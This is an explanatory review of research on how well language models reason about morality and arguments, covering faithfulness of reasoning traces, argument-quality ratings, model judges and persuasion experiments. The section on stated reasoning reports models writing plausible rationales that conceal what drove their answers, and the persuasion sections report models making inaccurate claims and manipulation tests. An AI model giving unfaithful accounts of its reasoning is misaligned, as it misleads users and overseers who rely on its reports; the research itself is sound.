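The *Nature* paper distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of morally relevant considerations. UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, explains why the researchers think ordinary tests can't establish competence. Models have in effect memorised the published test questions, along with what experts wrote about them. Small changes to a question can also change the answer. In one case,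 models gave opposite answers to identical questions when asked for a short open-ended reply instead of a choice from a list.

Haas and colleagues therefore want researchers to look for failures by asking models unfamiliar questions, and to vary both morally relevant and irrelevant details. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but normally fine when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. In the ward example, a competent model's verdict might change if the journey to the next hospital took fifty minutes instead of ten, but not if the town had a different name.

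Henselmans and colleagues argue that if a model were only imitating the surface of an argument, its defence should fail when someone asks critical questions about the individual steps. The defences mostly held up, which is evidence against a crude version of the facsimile hypothesis. But Walton's critical questions are in textbooks, and models have presumably read many good answers to similar questions, so a more thorough imitation could pass this test too. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) reports a less favourable result. The same models failed to give coherent moral verdicts when they acted as agents, so a model may defend each verdict well even when its verdicts don't fit together.

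Another difficulty with using models as judges is that the judge needs the competence it is supposed to detect, which *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) calls a "bootstrapping problem". The paper proposes checking whether a model keeps picking out the same moral features of a case when details that shouldn't matter are changed. This check doesn't require deciding whether each response is right, but a model could pass it while being consistently wrong.

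How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to know. The resident can check for herself whether P1 to P5 support closure. But to rely on the model's next argument without checking it, she needs to know whether its good answers come from an ability that will carry over to new cases.

### Whether the stated reasoning produced the answer

A model can also state good reasons that had little to do with its answer. A reasoning trace is the text a model generates on the way to an answer, and *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace "faithful" when it reflects the information the model relied on. Faithfulness is separate from validity, since a faithful trace can still contain a mistake.

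*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) represents the difference with a prompt *P*, a chain of thought *C* (the stated reasoning) and an answer *A*. When the reasoning is faithful, the prompt affects the answer through the chain of thought:

*P* → *C* → *A*

When it is unfaithful, the prompt affects the answer directly, and the chain of thought may only rationalise it:

*P* → *A*

One test is to alter the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a model's reasoning about the ward includes the forecast that births will fall by a third. If a researcher changes "fall" to "rise" and the model still recommends closure for the same stated reasons, the forecast probably didn't affect the recommendation.

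In another test, researchers add a hint to the question that points to a particular answer, identify cases in which the model relies on it, and check whether the reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports Chen and colleagues' (2025) finding that reasoning models mentioned their reliance on a hint less than 20 per cent of the time. A user's message can also contain a hint. If the resident wrote that the council needed to save money, the model might favour closure because of that remark but write four premises about births, outcomes, staff and safety.

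Training helps explain these results. Developers often reward a reasoning model for reaching the correct answer and give little or no weight to the content of its reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose developers rewarded correct answers and the right output format without directly considering the reasoning itself. Such training can make reasoning more useful to the model without making it an accurate report.

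Some reasoning comes too late to have produced the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared when nine open models internally settled on an answer with when they stated it, using seven sets of reasoning problems. The two often didn't match, most commonly because a model kept reasoning after it had settled. The models were small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the researchers could only estimate when each had settled. Reasoning can improve accuracy even when it conceals when the model settled, so the researchers don't conclude that it was useless.

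*Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) cites a stricter standard from Barez and colleagues, who require stated reasoning to be sound and complete and to affect the answer. They found that current methods often fail on all three. More encouragingly, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A model that can follow a hint straight to the answer doesn't need to reason, so the low figure from the hint tests may exaggerate how unfaithful reasoning is on hard questions. But a current model can easily write a plausible case for closing a ward, so the resident shouldn't assume that her question was hard.

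Unfaithful reasoning does little harm when she judges the inference, because all the premises are on the page, but it matters much more when she has to take a premise on trust. If the model first settled on closure and then added P3 because staff shortages are a common reason for closing wards, its assertion of P3 is no evidence about the staff. A faithful trace might have included "I have no information about the staff, but shortages are common", which would have let her disregard P3. It might also have shown her what the model left out. A writer who starts from the conclusion tends to choose premises that fit it, and a reader who sees only those premises can't tell how many others counted against it.

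Even a perfectly faithful trace wouldn't show that P3 was true. It could reveal that the model relied on a staff survey, but she would still have to find the survey.

### Replies to character attacks

Some challenges are aimed at the arguer. *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs* (Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak, 2026) compares how candidates and five models replied to character attacks in 97 exchanges from US presidential debates. Each model replied once as a generic debater and once as the candidate under attack. The researchers sorted the replies into three kinds. For example, a candidate accused of lacking the stamina to be president can point to her record of travel, deny that the accusation supports her opponent's conclusion, or call him a liar.

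| Respondent | Contradicts the accusation | Challenges the inference | Attacks the accuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human candidates | 59% | 9% | 32% |
| Models as generic debaters | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| Models in the candidate's role | 76% | 7% | 17% |

The models varied widely in how often they attacked the accuser. When acting as generic debaters, GPT-4.1 mini did so in 3 per cent of replies and Gemini 3.0 Pro in 24 per cent. One human expert and two models, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1, classified the replies, and the expert's agreement with each model was substantial but far from perfect. As in the study of moral dilemmas, the models that classified the replies were also among those being tested.

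Gajewska and colleagues treat the models' shortage of counterattacks as a lack of competence and blame safety training, though they didn't compare models with and without it. Their view makes sense if the aim is to imitate politicians, but presidential debates are a poor standard for reasonable argument. A candidate accused of lacking stamina may win over the audience by calling the opponent a liar, but that doesn't show that the candidate has stamina. If the aim is reasonable argument, the models' preference for answering the accusation is a strength, although the study counted the kinds of reply and didn't rate their quality.

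An attack on the arguer is still relevant to a premise like P3, which rests only on the model's word. The model can usefully reply only by giving a source.

### Models that ask the questions

Models can also challenge arguments, including those of other models. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (2025) tested eleven models on writing critical questions about arguments from four sources, with questions labelled useful, unhelpful or invalid. For the ward argument, "Could another hospital lend midwives?" would be useful, while "Why do people have babies?" would not. The paper found "substantial room for improvement".

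A competition in the same year asked for three useful questions about each contribution in a set taken from debates. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025), by the winning team, explains that a program gave each question the label of the closest match among reference questions that people had already labelled. Human evaluators judged any question without a close enough match. Human review matters here because the best question may be one that nobody thought of in advance. The final test covered only 34 contributions, however, and newer models may well do better.

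Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reasonable Parrots*, want models to question their users routinely. The name plays on "stochastic parrots", a well-known term for language models as systems that repeat patterns of words without understanding them. A reasonable parrot would still work this way, but it would give relevant arguments, support its claims with evidence and keep the discussion open. Musi and colleagues want to help people think, so they care more about the process of arguing than about the finished argument.

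One paper sketches a conversation with four characters, all played by one model. A Socratic parrot questions the user's starting point, a Cynical parrot attacks the user's arguments, an Eclectic parrot offers alternatives and an Aristotelian parrot points out weak reasoning and fallacies. In the paper's example, a child wants to persuade her parents to buy her a new smartphone. Ordinary ChatGPT gave her a list of tactics. The parrots asked why she needed the phone, and when she said that all her friends had one, they told her that this might not convince her parents. ChatGPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.7 Sonnet used all four characters, while Llama 3.1 used only two. These short dialogues are illustrations, and the paper reports no test of whether the parrots improve anyone's thinking.

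In their study of character attacks, Gajewska and colleagues found that giving a model a detailed role changed the mix of its replies but, in their view, didn't give it genuine argumentative reasoning. They conclude that prompting alone is not enough. This is an objection to the parrots, which are also roles in a prompt, but it has less force against parrots that only ask questions. "Could the hospital borrow midwives?" is a good question even if the model that generated it has no understanding of hospitals.

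The prototype's handling of evidence is a more serious weakness. Musi and colleagues want a reasonable parrot to support its claims, but they prompt the four characters only to challenge, rebut, criticise and suggest alternatives, never to cite a source. The Cynical parrot will also attack any argument it receives, so the fact that it objects is no more informative than the fact that a model will argue for closure. The resident has to judge each objection on its content.

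## Rated argument quality

The resident can examine one argument premise by premise, but this is too slow for anyone who has to compare thousands. Researchers who study arguments in bulk usually ask people to score them for quality, and now often ask language models too. What the scores measure depends on the question the raters answered and on what they did when they were unsure.

### A taxonomy of argument quality

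Wachsmuth and colleagues (2017) surveyed the literature on argument and identified 15 dimensions of quality, which many later studies use. Three correspond to the logical, rhetorical and dialectical views of a good argument, eleven are narrower dimensions within those three, and the last is overall quality. The table applies each dimension to the ward argument, following the definitions in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues, 2024).

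| Dimension | What earns a high score | Question about the ward argument |
|---|---|---|
| **Cogency** (logical) | Acceptable, relevant and sufficient premises | Do P1 to P4 justify closure? |
| Local acceptability | The premises are worthy of belief | Is P3 believable? |
| Local relevance | The premises support or attack the conclusion | Does a fall in births bear on closure? |
| Local sufficiency | The premises are enough to draw the conclusion | Could the hospital borrow midwives instead? |
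| **Effectiveness** (rhetorical) | The argument persuades its audience | Would it win over a public meeting? |
| Credibility | The author seems worthy of belief | Does the writer seem to know hospitals? |
| Emotional appeal | The audience becomes open to the argument | Does the mention of mothers' safety move people? |
| Clarity | The language is correct and unambiguous and keeps to the issue | How few is "few births"? |
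| Appropriateness | The language suits the issue | Is the tone right for a loss the town will feel? |
| Arrangement | The points come in the right order | Should safety come first? |
| **Reasonableness** (dialectical) | The argument is acceptable, relevant and sufficient in the wider discussion | Does it help the town settle the question? |
| Global acceptability | The audience accepts the use of the argument | Will residents agree to discuss it in these terms? |
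| Global relevance | It helps people reach agreement | Does it address what divides them? |
| Global sufficiency | It rebuts enough of the counterarguments | Does it answer the point about long journeys? |
| **Overall quality** | The argument is good in total | How good is it, all things considered? |

Wachsmuth and colleagues call their dialectical dimension "reasonableness", using the word more narrowly than the earlier sections do. A ward manager might write a two-line note that the staff are leaving and attach their resignation letters. The note would score badly on global sufficiency because it answers no objections, but anyone who reads the letters has an excellent reason to believe it. A polished article that answers every objection with invented figures might get a high dialectical score from raters who didn't check the figures, but it would give them no good reason to believe its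 conclusion. Of the three main dimensions, cogency comes closest to the broader sense, if raters are strict about which premises they accept. Calling the narrower score "dialectical quality" would avoid confusion.

### How far people agree

Wachsmuth and colleagues had three experts rate 320 short arguments from online debates on 16 topics, such as whether television is better than books. The experts scored each dimension of quality as low, medium or high, or said they couldn't judge it. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues later asked 108 students with no training in the field to rate the same arguments using simpler definitions.

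The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict, and negative when they disagree systematically. The experts' overall alpha was 0.40 and the students' was 0.37. The experts agreed most on dialectical quality (0.45) and least on appropriateness and on whether an argument rebuts enough counterarguments (both 0.17).

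These figures are low, and they probably overstate the agreement among both experts and students. The researchers chose the three experts from a pool of seven for how well they agreed in a trial. When an argument had more than three student ratings, the researchers kept the three that agreed most.

Some of the disagreement must be carelessness or fatigue, but some may come from real differences in standards. Suppose an accountant and a midwife both read the ward argument carefully and rate it for sufficiency. The accountant gives it a high score because he thinks a ward should close once its costs outweigh its benefits. The midwife gives it a low score because she thinks nobody should close a ward before trying every alternative. Their average, "medium", reflects neither rater's judgment. Asking the same people to rate the argument again a month later would help separate the two causes, because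 careless ratings would change while a difference in standards would persist.

Alpha across experts and students was 0.25, lower than within either group, which suggests that the two groups applied somewhat different standards. The researchers had given them differently worded definitions, which may account for part of the gap.

Raters can agree much better if they first settle what the questions mean. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2025), five professional annotators scored 51 debates after a trial round in which their feedback shaped the instructions. Their agreement averaged 0.86 on weighted kappa across seven criteria, such as whether the reasons were relevant and whether the speaker had dealt with counterarguments. Agreement on who had won the debate was only 0.41, so sharing a method for judging the parts of a debate didn't lead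 the annotators to combine those judgments in the same way.

### Ratings and pairwise comparisons

A rater who scores one argument at a time needs a fixed standard for "medium", but that standard may differ between raters or drift over time. Many researchers therefore show raters two arguments and ask which is better. Raters find this easier, but researchers then have to convert the comparisons into scores.

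The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each argument *i* a positive strength γᵢ, and the probability that raters prefer *i* to *j* is:

*P*(*i* beats *j*) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

An argument with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 in 75 per cent of comparisons, since 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.75. Software finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded choices.

Researchers often report the natural logarithm of the strength, *s* = ln γ, as the score, because only the gap between two scores then matters:

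*P*(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*sᵢ* − *sⱼ*))

A gap of zero means that each argument has an even chance of winning. A gap of 1.1 is about the natural logarithm of 3, so the better argument has odds of 3 to 1 and wins about 75 per cent of the time. With a gap of 2.2, it wins about 90 per cent of the time.

Suppose version X of the ward argument cites a staff survey, Y cites a named midwife and Z cites no source. If X beats Y in 75 per cent of comparisons and Y beats Z in 75 per cent, the model predicts that X will beat Z in 90 per cent, even if no rater has compared X with Z. The prediction depends on all the raters placing the arguments on the same scale. If half care about evidence and half about brevity, a single set of strengths may not fit their choices well.

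Scores from comparisons are also only relative. Adding 10 to every score would change none of the predictions, so a high score can mean that an argument is good or that its rivals were terrible. The resident wants to know whether the ward argument is good enough to act on, and she couldn't learn that from the fact that it beats most arguments for closing wards.

### How closely models match human scores

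In an early test of models as raters, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, both long since replaced, to rate the same arguments that the experts and students had rated. The models were far more consistent than the people. Repeated runs of PaLM 2 had an alpha of about 0.98 when it gave only a score, but below 0.8 when it also had to explain the score. However, repeated runs of one model are more like one rater repeating an answer than several raters agreeing, so this consistency doesn't show that the ratings are right.

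The researchers compared the models with people only on arguments that all three experts, or all three students, had scored the same. PaLM 2's alpha with the experts reached 0.71 on appropriateness and on global relevance. GPT-3.5 tended to disagree with the experts on whether the premises were sufficient, with alpha values between −0.16 and −0.40 depending on the prompt.

The study recommends models as additional raters because adding runs of PaLM 2 increased overall agreement. Alpha was 0.40 for the three experts alone, 0.37 with one run added, 0.44 with three and 0.50 with five. Since the runs were almost identical, much of the increase must come from their agreement with each other.

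A larger test, *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, May 2026), gave 12 open-weight models 13,952 pairs of arguments on 20 debate topics. For logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality, crowd workers had already chosen the better argument in each pair or declared a tie. Each model judged every pair three times, and the researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry ranking to its majority choices.

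The best model, Llama-70B, saw three examples of human choices on each topic and agreed with the crowd worker on 53 per cent of pairs. Random guessing scored 36 per cent, and always choosing the first argument scored 47 per cent. The correlation between Llama-70B's ranking and the human ranking was 0.48 (1 means identical order and 0 means no relation), compared with 0.12 for always choosing the first argument. Llama-70B therefore captured some of what the workers valued but missed much of it.

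Ocampo and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, which they call moderate. Kappa should be about zero for random guessing, but they report 0.29 for it. Under the usual formula, 53 per cent agreement would probably give a kappa between 0.1 and 0.3, so the rank correlation is the safer figure.

A correlation of 0.48 is hard to evaluate because only one worker judged each pair. If a second worker would often have disagreed with the first, no judge could match these choices closely. The study also provides some evidence that models have a shared standard that differs from people's. The rankings from Llama-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, a model from a different company, correlated at 0.82, far more than either did with the human ranking. Noise in the human choices could explain part of this difference, but people may still disagree with several models even when those models are unanimous.

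Llama-70B did almost equally well on all three kinds of quality. Ocampo and colleagues take this to mean that the three are equally hard to judge. The workers, the model or both may instead have formed one general impression and used it for every question. The prompts didn't tell the models to ignore the other two kinds when judging one, and the researchers accept that this could have blurred the results.

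*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, April 2026) combines 33 earlier datasets into 46 tasks covering five skills: finding arguments in a text, identifying their perspective, assessing their quality, analysing their reasoning and generating new ones. The nine quality tasks include choosing the better of two arguments and deciding whether a claim needs revision. The researchers tested 11 models and concluded that assessing quality seems to be the hardest of the five skills.

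Given only a description of each task, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, had average F1 scores of 0.61 for perspective, 0.56 for reasoning, 0.54 for finding arguments and 0.44 for quality. (The tasks that involve generating text use a different measure.) Larger models did better than smaller ones at most skills, but size helped least with quality.

The ranking of skills depends on the prompt. Quality was the lowest of these four scores for eight of the 11 models when they answered directly, but for only five when the researchers told them to think step by step. Low scores can also come from the ratings used as correct answers. One of the nine tasks uses expert ratings that Wachsmuth and colleagues collected, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.50 on it. Ajjour and colleagues then trained eight open models on part of those ratings, and the best still scored only 0.56. If three experts often can't agree on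 a score, a model will struggle to predict it however well it understands the argument.

GPT-4.1 and the open models in both studies are well behind the frontier, so newer models may get closer to human scores, but they will be graded against the same answer keys.

### Whether model judges follow an argument's structure

A judge could match human scores fairly well just by rewarding fluent writing. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models follow how arguments attack or support one another by comparing the models' rankings with a formal calculation. It uses debates in which people had already recorded these relations. The models saw only the text of the arguments, in order, and had to rank them by strength.

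The calculation, called QuAD, works on a map of attacks like Dung's framework but gives each argument a degree of strength. Every argument starts at 0.5. Supporters raise its score and attackers lower it, and strong attackers lower it more than weak ones. An attacker with score *v* multiplies its target's score by 1 − *v*. In the earlier chain, A recommends closing the ward, B objects that journeys would be risky and C replies that midwives could staff the ambulances:

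- C has no attackers and stays at 0.5.
- B falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25.
- A falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375.

Without C's reply, B would stay at 0.5 and A would fall to 0.25. The reply raises A's score but doesn't fully restore it, whereas in Dung's framework A is fully accepted.

On 19 short debates from an online encyclopedia, four models given a plain instruction had an average rank correlation of 0.11 with QuAD. The average rose to 0.46 when the prompt included three examples that spelled out the reasoning. On three acts of the jury play *Twelve Angry Men*, the averages with the same prompts were 0.11 and 0.35, and the models did best on the shortest act. DeepSeek R1, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, did worse than all four on the encyclopedia debates, partly because it often broke the required format.

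A model can judge arguments well and still have a low correlation with QuAD. QuAD starts every argument at 0.5 regardless of its content, so an absurd claim that nobody attacked keeps its score. The models were instructed to consider logical strength as well as attacks and support, so a model that marked down the absurd claim would be following its instructions, but its correlation with QuAD would fall.

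In a cleaner test, Sanayei and colleagues asked the models to list which arguments attacked or supported which. A link counted only if the model got both arguments, the direction and the type right. On the encyclopedia debates, the average F1 score was 0.31 without examples and 0.71 with three. These models, all from 2024, could therefore recover much of a short debate's structure when given examples.

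De Wynter and Yuan are more pessimistic. They asked four models to judge the 51 debates that their annotators had scored, 38 between a person and a model and 13 between two models. Agreement between the judges and the annotators averaged 0.3 at best, against 0.86 among the annotators. The judges often reported that a speaker had given no reasons where the annotators had found some, and sometimes didn't recognise an argument as one.

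The judges' scores also often did not match their choice of winner. On average, a judge chose the player whose arguments it had given the highest total score in only 55 per cent of cases, compared with 73 per cent for the annotators. DeepSeek R1 did so in 35 per cent. Some mismatch is legitimate, since one decisive argument can outweigh five decent ones, but this is also true of human judgements.

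de Wynter and Yuan conclude that models don't understand the debates or even the task. Their results certainly show that these judges were poor substitutes for the annotators. Whether the cause is a lack of understanding is less clear. The annotators had helped to refine their instructions, while the judges received the finished version, and two of the four often failed to follow the required format. The large gains that Sanayei and colleagues got from worked examples suggest that some failures of this kind come from the prompt. De Wynter and Yuan did try a program that automatically improved the prompt for one judge, GPT-4o, and it made little difference.

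### Biases of model judges

Averaging a judge's verdicts over many arguments mostly cancels out random mistakes, but it doesn't remove bias, because a biased judge repeats the same mistake.

In Ocampo and colleagues' study, Mistral-22B and Olmo2-7B tended to choose the second argument in a pair, whatever the arguments were. Crowd workers had preferred the second argument in about 40 per cent of pairs, so the models agreed with them at a respectable rate, but the resulting rankings had almost no relation to the human ones. Researchers can detect this position bias by showing each pair again in reverse order and counting a win only when the model picks the same argument both times.

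Order matters in longer discussions too. Sanayei and colleagues shuffled the arguments in the debates they gave Llama 3 70B, without changing which arguments attacked which. On the encyclopedia debates, the model's correlation with QuAD fell from 0.45 to 0.34 under the best prompt and from 0.04 to −0.14 under the plain one. The model had apparently been using the order to infer what each argument was replying to. People do this too, and it is sensible in ordinary conversation, but it means that the same arguments can get different scores in a different order.

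**Length.** With the plain prompt, the models' rankings in the same study were most accurate for the shortest quarter of arguments, with a correlation of 0.42, and least accurate for the second-longest quarter, at 0.11. With the best prompt, accuracy hardly varied with length. These figures show where the judges made more mistakes, but not whether they preferred long arguments, as people often suspect of model judges. A direct test would be to pad an argument, for example with a paragraph on the hospital's history, and check whether its score went up.

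**Style.** Ocampo and colleagues warn that a model might give a flawed argument a high logical score because the argument sounds confident, but they didn't test for this. Whether a preference for good style is a bias depends on what the judge is scoring. The taxonomy includes clarity and arrangement in rhetorical quality, so a judge should reward them when scoring that. But it shouldn't rate P3 as more acceptable just because P3 is well written. Researchers could test for this bias by asking for plain and polished versions of the same argument and comparing their cogency scores.

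De Wynter and Yuan's model judges named the second player as the winner in 62 per cent of cases on average, while the annotators did so in 37 per cent. Part of the gap comes from draws, which the annotators declared in 24 per cent of debates and the judges in at most 4 per cent. The judges may also have favoured text written by models, since the second player was always a model in debates with a human. They may also have favoured whoever was listed second. None of the debating models served as judges, so the study didn't test whether a model prefers its own work. In the critical-question study, Claude showed no preference for its own work.

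A judge that takes part in a conversation can also change its verdict when someone objects to it, a problem that belongs with sycophancy.

### Rating a premise that nobody can check

None of these studies required raters to check whether a premise was true. The raters judged unsourced claims like P3, taken from short online posts, by what was on the screen.

The definition of local acceptability makes this possible, because an expert should accept a premise if they rationally think it is true or "see no reason for not believing that it may be true". P3 easily meets this standard, since hospital staff do leave, small wards do struggle to recruit, and the rater knows nothing about this ward that would count against the claim. The students' version is even looser, requiring only that the reasons are believable and "could be true".

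Suppose the model had instead claimed that most of the ward's staff plan to stay. The rater would accept this too, because hospital staff do stay and the rater knows nothing against it, yet the two claims can't both be true. A high score for acceptability therefore shows that P3 fits what the rater believes about hospitals in general. This helps to catch implausible premises, but a language model can produce plausible claims about any ward, so plausibility is the quality that least distinguishes a well-founded premise from an invented one.

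Under Govier's stricter conditions, the resident could only suppose P3 for the sake of argument. A rater who had learned those conditions might give P3 a low score, while a colleague using the definition above gave it a high one. Neither would have made a mistake. They would disagree because they used different standards, and a low alpha can conceal such differences.

A careful rater could also refuse to score P3. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues used a scale that included "cannot judge", but the models hardly ever withheld a score for lack of evidence. GPT-3.5 gave no score in 214 of 21,120 cases, about 1 per cent. PaLM 2 gave none in about 23 per cent, mostly because its content policies blocked arguments on subjects such as pornography.

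Agreement between raters wouldn't reveal the problem. The students agreed most on local acceptability, with an alpha of 0.43, compared with 0.33 for the experts. Choosing the most consistent student ratings may explain part of that, but it is also easier to agree on whether something could be true than on whether it deserves belief. The models mostly did well here too. Seven of the eight combinations of model and prompt had an alpha between 0.43 and 0.59 when compared with ratings on which the experts were unanimous. The models could predict which premises experts would find believable, but nobody in the exercise had checked whether any of the premises were true.

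Researchers could fix much of this by asking raters two questions: how plausible P3 is, and what the argument offers in support of it. The possible answers to the second would be nothing, an unnamed source, a source the rater could look up, or a source the rater had opened. P3 would probably get "high" for the first and "nothing" for the second. Raters don't need to know about the ward to answer the second question, so they should agree on it more easily. A model could answer it for thousands of arguments, as long as it opened the sources before giving the top mark.

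## Persuasiveness

Persuasiveness is how much an argument changes the beliefs or behaviour of its audience. Raters who score rhetorical quality estimate this effect, but researchers can observe it only by giving the argument to an audience. The effect depends on the audience as well as the argument, so a speech that persuades one town council may annoy another.

People can reject a reasonable argument and accept an unreasonable one. Suppose a statistician tells a public meeting that closing a maternity ward would make mothers safer, citing a careful comparison of similar hospitals. She reads out tables for forty minutes and nobody changes their mind. A councillor then announces that 19 of the ward's 30 staff said in a March survey that they would leave within a year, and half the audience comes to support closure. But there was no survey, and the councillor got the figures from a language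 model without checking them.

### How researchers measure persuasion

Most experiments on people measure belief before and after a conversation. Participants rate how far they agree with a statement, such as "The ward should close", on a scale from 0 to 100. They then talk to the persuader and rate the statement again. A control group has no persuasive conversation, because people may also change their answers for other reasons, such as having had longer to think. The persuasive effect is:

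effect = average final rating with the persuader − average final rating in the control group

If the two averages are 58 and 50, the effect is eight percentage points. This could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot.

Other experiments measure behaviour, such as how much money participants give to charity. This is usually a harder test than asking participants to report their views on a slider, because donating costs them money.

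Researchers can also measure persuasiveness without human participants. They can have a second model play the listener and compare its stated beliefs before and after the argument, or have a model rate how persuasive the text is. Whichever measure they use, an argument that cites an invented survey scores as high as one that cites a real survey if the two have the same effect.

### Automated tests

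Automated tests are cheap, and researchers can use them to study fraud and other manipulation that would be unethical to try on people. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran nine published tests on the same fifteen models. In one, the model tries to persuade a simulated person to eat less meat. In others, it rewrites a text to be more persuasive, plays a con artist asking for donations, or tries to get another model to say a codeword without noticing.

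The tests ranked the models in quite different orders, which suggests that they don't all measure one ability. Across the eight tests that gave stable results, the average rank correlation was 0.25, and among the five frontier models it was zero. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another.

Part of the disagreement comes from refusals, which scored zero. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to play the codeword game. Leaving out refused and empty attempts raised the average correlation to 0.34. Some models also refused indirectly. When asked to write paragraphs supporting false claims, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim 64 per cent of the time. When it did argue for the false claim, it convinced the simulated listener in 91 per cent of cases, compared with 63 per cent for the median model. A model that would be good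 at manipulating people can therefore score low because it refuses to do so.

Agreement between tests also seems to depend on the kind of task. The five tests of open, rational persuasion agreed moderately (0.56), while the three tests of manipulation hardly agreed (0.03). With so few tests, this difference could be due to chance. General ability explains some of the agreement, since one test ranked the models in almost the same order as a combined score for knowledge and instruction-following.

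Tests with simulated listeners also assume that models change their minds for the same reasons as people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) checked this with posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and invite others to dispute it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their minds. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each pair responding to the same post, with one reply that earned a delta and one that didn't. Eight models then played the poster and decided whether each reply had changed their view.

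The models were wrong in 41 to 46 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Cohen's kappa, which is zero for chance agreement, was between 0.08 and 0.18. A poster who hadn't read a reply would not have given it a delta, so some of these errors may not be due to the models. But the models agreed with one another considerably more than with the posters. Ocampo and colleagues found the same pattern when models ranked arguments.

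People and models were both more likely to accept long replies and replies with links. People also favoured replies that brought in new material, while models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. Confident language made people more likely to accept a reply but had no reliable effect on models. Models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. Chen and colleagues add that models favour formatting such as bullet points, but their estimates of its effect were almost the same for people and models.

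### Political conversations with models

Experiments on people avoid these problems. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models, each instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with the position before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

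Talking to GPT-4o changed opinions 41 per cent more than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained.

The models used one of eight randomly assigned persuasion strategies. The most effective was to provide facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The plain instruction outperformed both recasting the issue in terms of the listener's moral values and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's own experiences. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point.

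Strategies that produced more factual claims were generally more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. The researchers checked the claims using a model with web search, whose ratings correlated closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 per cent of 466,769 claims as accurate. But some changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, as the table shows in percentage points.

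| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Open models: choosing the reply predicted to persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Open models: training on successful conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B: instruction to invent information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

The last two rows suggest that inaccuracy doesn't make a model persuasive. Training on successful conversations made the models more accurate without making them less persuasive, and telling a model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. The errors look more like a by-product, perhaps because a model that has to supply many facts runs out of reliable ones.

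Inaccurate claims are still common. In the most persuasive set-ups, models made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30 per cent were inaccurate, compared with averages of under six claims and 16 per cent. A participant would have encountered roughly seven inaccurate claims instead of one.

### Models against expert persuaders

An effect of ten points is hard to interpret without knowing how well a skilled person would do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with several groups of people in four experiments involving 6,923 listeners. The first three measured opinions on ten UK policies.

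| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | Models' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for eight hours of coaching, during which they practised against the model and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After the coaching, they made 54 per cent more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could be due to chance.

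The models' main advantage was speed. On average, they wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held a model to human speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. This is good evidence that the amount of text matters. The limit also made the messages shorter and slower, so we can't tell whether making fewer factual claims was the reason. But the limit lowered listeners' ratings of enjoyment less than their ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned.

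In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the model raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. This shows that models can affect what people do with small sums, though an unexpected bonus is easier to give away than money already in a bank account.

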